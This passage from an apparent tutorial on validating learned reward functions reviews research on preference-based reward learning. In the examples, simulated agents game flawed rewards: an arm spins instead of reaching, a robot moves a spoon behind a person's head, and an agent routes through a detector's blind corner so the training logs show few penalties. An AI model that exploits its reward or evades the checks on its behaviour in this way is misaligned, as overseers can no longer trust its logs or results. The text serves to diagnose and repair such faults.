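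A low score saves the designer from training an agent on a useless reward. A high score is much weaker evidence, as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows with three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons answered by a program with access to the true reward. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

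| Task | Test pairs in the right order | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed agents higher returns than the successful ones, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In the reaching task, the failed agents' return was 45.0 and the successful agents' was 3.4.

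The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in either direction, like −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d. Both formulas give a higher reward at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth than at 30. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| gives −20, but −d gives +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly all the trajectories used for fitting and testing approached from the front, so the test pairs could hardly reveal the difference between the two formulas.

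In the reaching task, the network relied on a cue that merely accompanied good behaviour, a mistake known as causal confusion. The arm's joints moved slightly faster in the better trajectories, so the network gave a small reward for speed. The agent folded its arm and spun far faster than in any of the clips, which earned more reward than reaching the target. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the network's input, the agents performed much better. A designer whose agent works on pixels can't do this, because joint speed isn't a separate input that can be removed.

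Mistakes in the answers made the agents worse but did not always lower the test score. Some rewards that ordered 99.5% of pairs correctly led to worse agents than rewards that ordered 98.5% correctly and had learned from less data.

The designer can strengthen this check by repeating it after a trial training run, using new pairs that each compare the trained agent's behaviour with a good trajectory. A few such pairs would have exposed the problem, because anyone would choose reaching over spinning, while the learned reward strongly favours spinning.

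### Rewards that fit the same answers

Even unlimited comparisons may leave several rewards that fit equally well, so that the true reward is only partially identifiable. Held-out pairs can't distinguish between these rewards, because they all score the same on those pairs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain for several kinds of data, and when the choice between them matters.

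Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we give every state s a number Φ(s) and change the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 5 inside the ladder task's storage area and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the agent gains 5 points when it enters the area and loses them when it leaves. A run that starts and ends outside has the same return as before, so comparisons of complete runs can't reveal the change. This isn't a problem, because a change of this form never affects which policies are optimal.

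Comparisons made without mistakes leave a more serious ambiguity if outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier driving example, a crash has a return of −50. A user who always picked the better outcome would give the same answers if a crash had a return of −500. But the driver who crashes on one trip in ten would then have an expected return of −41 instead of 4, and would rank below a parked car.

Users' occasional mistakes can resolve this. If people err more often when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of their errors indicates the size of the gap. The proof assumes unlimited answers and errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a designer shouldn't rely on it. It is safer to ask about the risk itself, for example whether the user would rather stay parked or take a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

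The length of the clips also matters. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons between single-step clips can't reveal the discount factor either. Using clips of different lengths would help with both.

A new environment can expose ambiguity that caused no trouble in the old one. Comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps that were impossible when the user made them. If a wall enclosed part of every training map, the reward behind the wall is arbitrary, and an agent on a map with a gap in the wall might go straight there.

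### Testing a detector on the trained agent's states

If the reward depends on a concept, the designer also has to test the detector for that concept. Suppose the ladder agent, acting at random, is in the storage area in 200 of 10,000 states. A detector that misses 2% of these and gives no false alarms makes four mistakes, so it is 99.96% accurate. But all four mistakes could be in one corner of the area that the agent seldom reaches at random and where it can pick up the broken ladder.

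With the experiment's original reward and a penalty of 2 for each detected storage state, the returns without discounting are:

| Route | Steps | Storage states | Detected | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Broken ladder, usual way | 20 | 2 | 2 | −1.09 |
| Broken ladder, through the corner | 24 | 2 | 0 | 2.892 |

Training favours the corner, even though reaching it takes four extra steps. The detector used to miss 2% of the agent's storage states and now misses all of them. Even if the detector caught one of the two states in the corner, that route would return 0.892, still more than the planks. The training log would show few or no penalties, which a designer could easily mistake for success.

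A missed state appears in only one of every 2,500 images of random behaviour but in two of every 24 images of the trained agent's behaviour, so a person who looked through the images from a single run would find the fault. The designer can then label states from that corner, retrain the detector and train the agent again. This can take several rounds, because the new agent may find another gap.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed the same kind of exploitation with complete reward models. Their simplest world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent should stay in the inner one. The agents that supplied the clips mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward network gave some states there unjustified high rewards. Some new agents trained on the finished reward did much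 better than the agent that had supplied the clips, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this world. The networks learned from different samples of the data, and their average gave less extreme rewards in unfamiliar states, so every new agent did at least as well as the original. A designer could average several detectors in the same way, though this wouldn't help if they all missed the same corner.

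Tien and colleagues tried penalizing their agents for straying from the behaviour in the clips, but the agents performed even worse because they learned to exploit the penalty as well.

### Learning a reward that people can read

The third check is to read the reward function and work out what it would favour. A reward network has to be simplified or built differently before people can read it, and several researchers have used decision trees. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, describe a tree that applies a series of tests to each step, such as whether the speed is at least 10, to reach a leaf that holds the reward for that step.

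Their algorithm first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each trajectory, then divides that score equally among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average for all the steps that end up in it. Suppose one 20-step run scores 10 and never enters the storage area, while another scores −10 and spends 5 of its 20 steps there. Each step counts as 0.5 in the first run and −0.5 in the second. The leaf for storage steps gets −0.5, and the leaf for all other steps gets

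(20 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.5) / 35 = 0.07

The algorithm keeps splitting leaves wherever a new test most improves the fit. A person can read the tree as a set of rules and trace how new answers change it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) uses such trees as a compromise between weighted sums and neural networks.

A tree can reveal a fault that the agent's ordinary behaviour does not. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained a tree for CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. They trained it on comparisons of random behaviour, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track. The tree tested the pole's angle but had no clear limit on the cart's position.

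Agents trained on this reward still did about as well as agents trained on a neural network's reward, as long as the cart started near the middle of the track, so someone watching them would have had no reason to worry. The missing limit in the tree suggested a better experiment, starting the cart near the end of the track.

Trees are harder to read if the input is an image, because each test is then a small neural network. Kalra and Brown sort images by how likely a test is to send them down the left branch, so that a person can guess what the test responds to. Averaging the reward over all the leaves gives the agent a smoother reward to learn from, but using only the most likely leaf makes each reward easier to trace.

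Another design is the concept bottleneck of Laguna and colleagues, which computes the reward for a language model's answer from predicted concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. A designer can therefore see which concept lowered an answer's score. Labelling every concept in every answer would cost too much, so the system requests the labels it estimates to be most informative. Each concept's predictor still needs to be tested separately on the trained model's answers, because a predictor named "correctness" may respond to a confident tone.

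### Explaining a reward network

If the reward is already an ordinary network, the designer can simplify it before plotting it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, replace a learned reward with a simpler, equivalent one. In the storage example, this could remove the 5 points for entering and leaving, which would otherwise look like a bonus for breaking the rule.

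The designer can also alter one thing in a trajectory and see how the reward changes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a method that shows part of a trajectory next to an altered version, with the average reward for each. An observer who didn't know whether a network penalized the storage area or the broken ladder could compare a walk through the area with and without the ladder.

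Studies with people suggest that such explanations help if they are short. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), participants understood rewards less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Summaries that grouped details were the next most effective and reduced the workload for complex rewards.

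A user may also understand a reward's terms but fail to predict the behaviour they lead to. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found that agreement between a person and an agent had two components. One was whether they had similar features and weights in mind, and the other was whether they would choose similar behaviour. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) includes survey questions that test the second component by showing people the value of each region of a grid and asking them to pick the path with the highest reward. For the ladder task, a designer can similarly show the user a map and ask which route the agent will take.

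More information doesn't guarantee better understanding. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a study in which 124 people tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen the agent was responding to, some saw bars for the types of reward it expected, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

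There is less evidence that readable rewards help people catch mistakes. In the first TAC study by Muslimani and colleagues, about six of the 11 practitioners did no better than chance at picking the better reward when they were given only the reward functions. Several said they had to rely on intuition. Kalra and Brown spotted the missing limit in their tree, but they had written the rule the tree was supposed to contain. A user who didn't know the rule might see a tidy tree about pole angles and approve it.

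### Watching new behaviour and measuring it

Watching the agent is still necessary after the other checks, and it works best in situations that the comparisons didn't cover. For the ladder agent, these situations could include new maps, unusual starting positions or a storage area that blocks the shortest route. If the reward tree has no limit on some quantity, the designer should start the agent where a limit would matter.

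A designer who wants to reuse a reward should also train several new agents on it, because good behaviour from the first agent can be misleading. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments with a simulated running robot, giving the first agent more training between rounds of comparisons made it run better, but new agents trained on the final reward ran worse. The comparisons had probably come to show mostly good running, so the reward was less useful for training an agent that could not yet run. This matters less to a designer who will keep the first agent and discard the reward.

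People can watch only a limited number of runs. If a fault appears in 5% of them, someone has to watch 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A program can check thousands of runs, provided that it measures the right quantity without relying on the reward's own detector. For the storage area, it could use the agent's true position in the simulator. The program needs a sensor reading for anything that doesn't show on video, such as how hard the Assistax robot pressed on its patient's arm.

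Seeing that a robot behaves wrongly may not be enough for users to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot follow its current reward, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the true reward. After participants watched the robot, the learned reward worsened by 0.016, about the same as with no guidance.

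The improvement was small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. The algorithm also gave the demonstrations more weight on that feature, which may explain part of the improvement. Outside such a study, a robot would have to find the feature itself. Merker and colleagues propose looking for one that varies unusually widely across the demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady if they are paying attention to it. Wide variation can also mean that the user doesn't care about the feature, so the robot has to ask.

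### From the symptom to the repair

When an agent misbehaves, the designer should first compute the return of a bad trajectory and a good one under the current reward. If the good one has the higher return, the reward ranks them correctly and the fault is probably in the training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training would fix this better than changing the reward.

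If the bad trajectory has the higher return, the reward needs repair. The designer can compare the two trajectories term by term:

| Sign | Probable fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All the terms have similar values, but the user clearly prefers one trajectory | Missing feature | Measure whatever differs and add it |
| The terms are measured correctly, but the worse trajectory still wins | Wrong weight | Ask the user about that trade-off and refit |
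| A concept's value contradicts what a person sees | Bad grounding | Label similar states and retrain the detector |
| The user answers the same question differently on different occasions | Unreliable answers | Show more of the behaviour or ask easier questions |

Collecting more comparisons won't supply a missing feature in any of the four cases. In a version of the feeding task where the reward model couldn't observe the food, Tien and colleagues found that the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information affected the reward model much more than the agent.

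A feature can be missing in practice even if the model has all the data needed to compute it. In the scratching task, a successful scratch depends on contact, movement and force together. More comparisons, a larger network, error-free answers and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce an agent that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

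If nobody can name the missing feature, the designer can use PBRR to fit a correction to the existing reward. The next agent, trained on the corrected reward, will visit different states, so the designer has to run the checks again on that agent.
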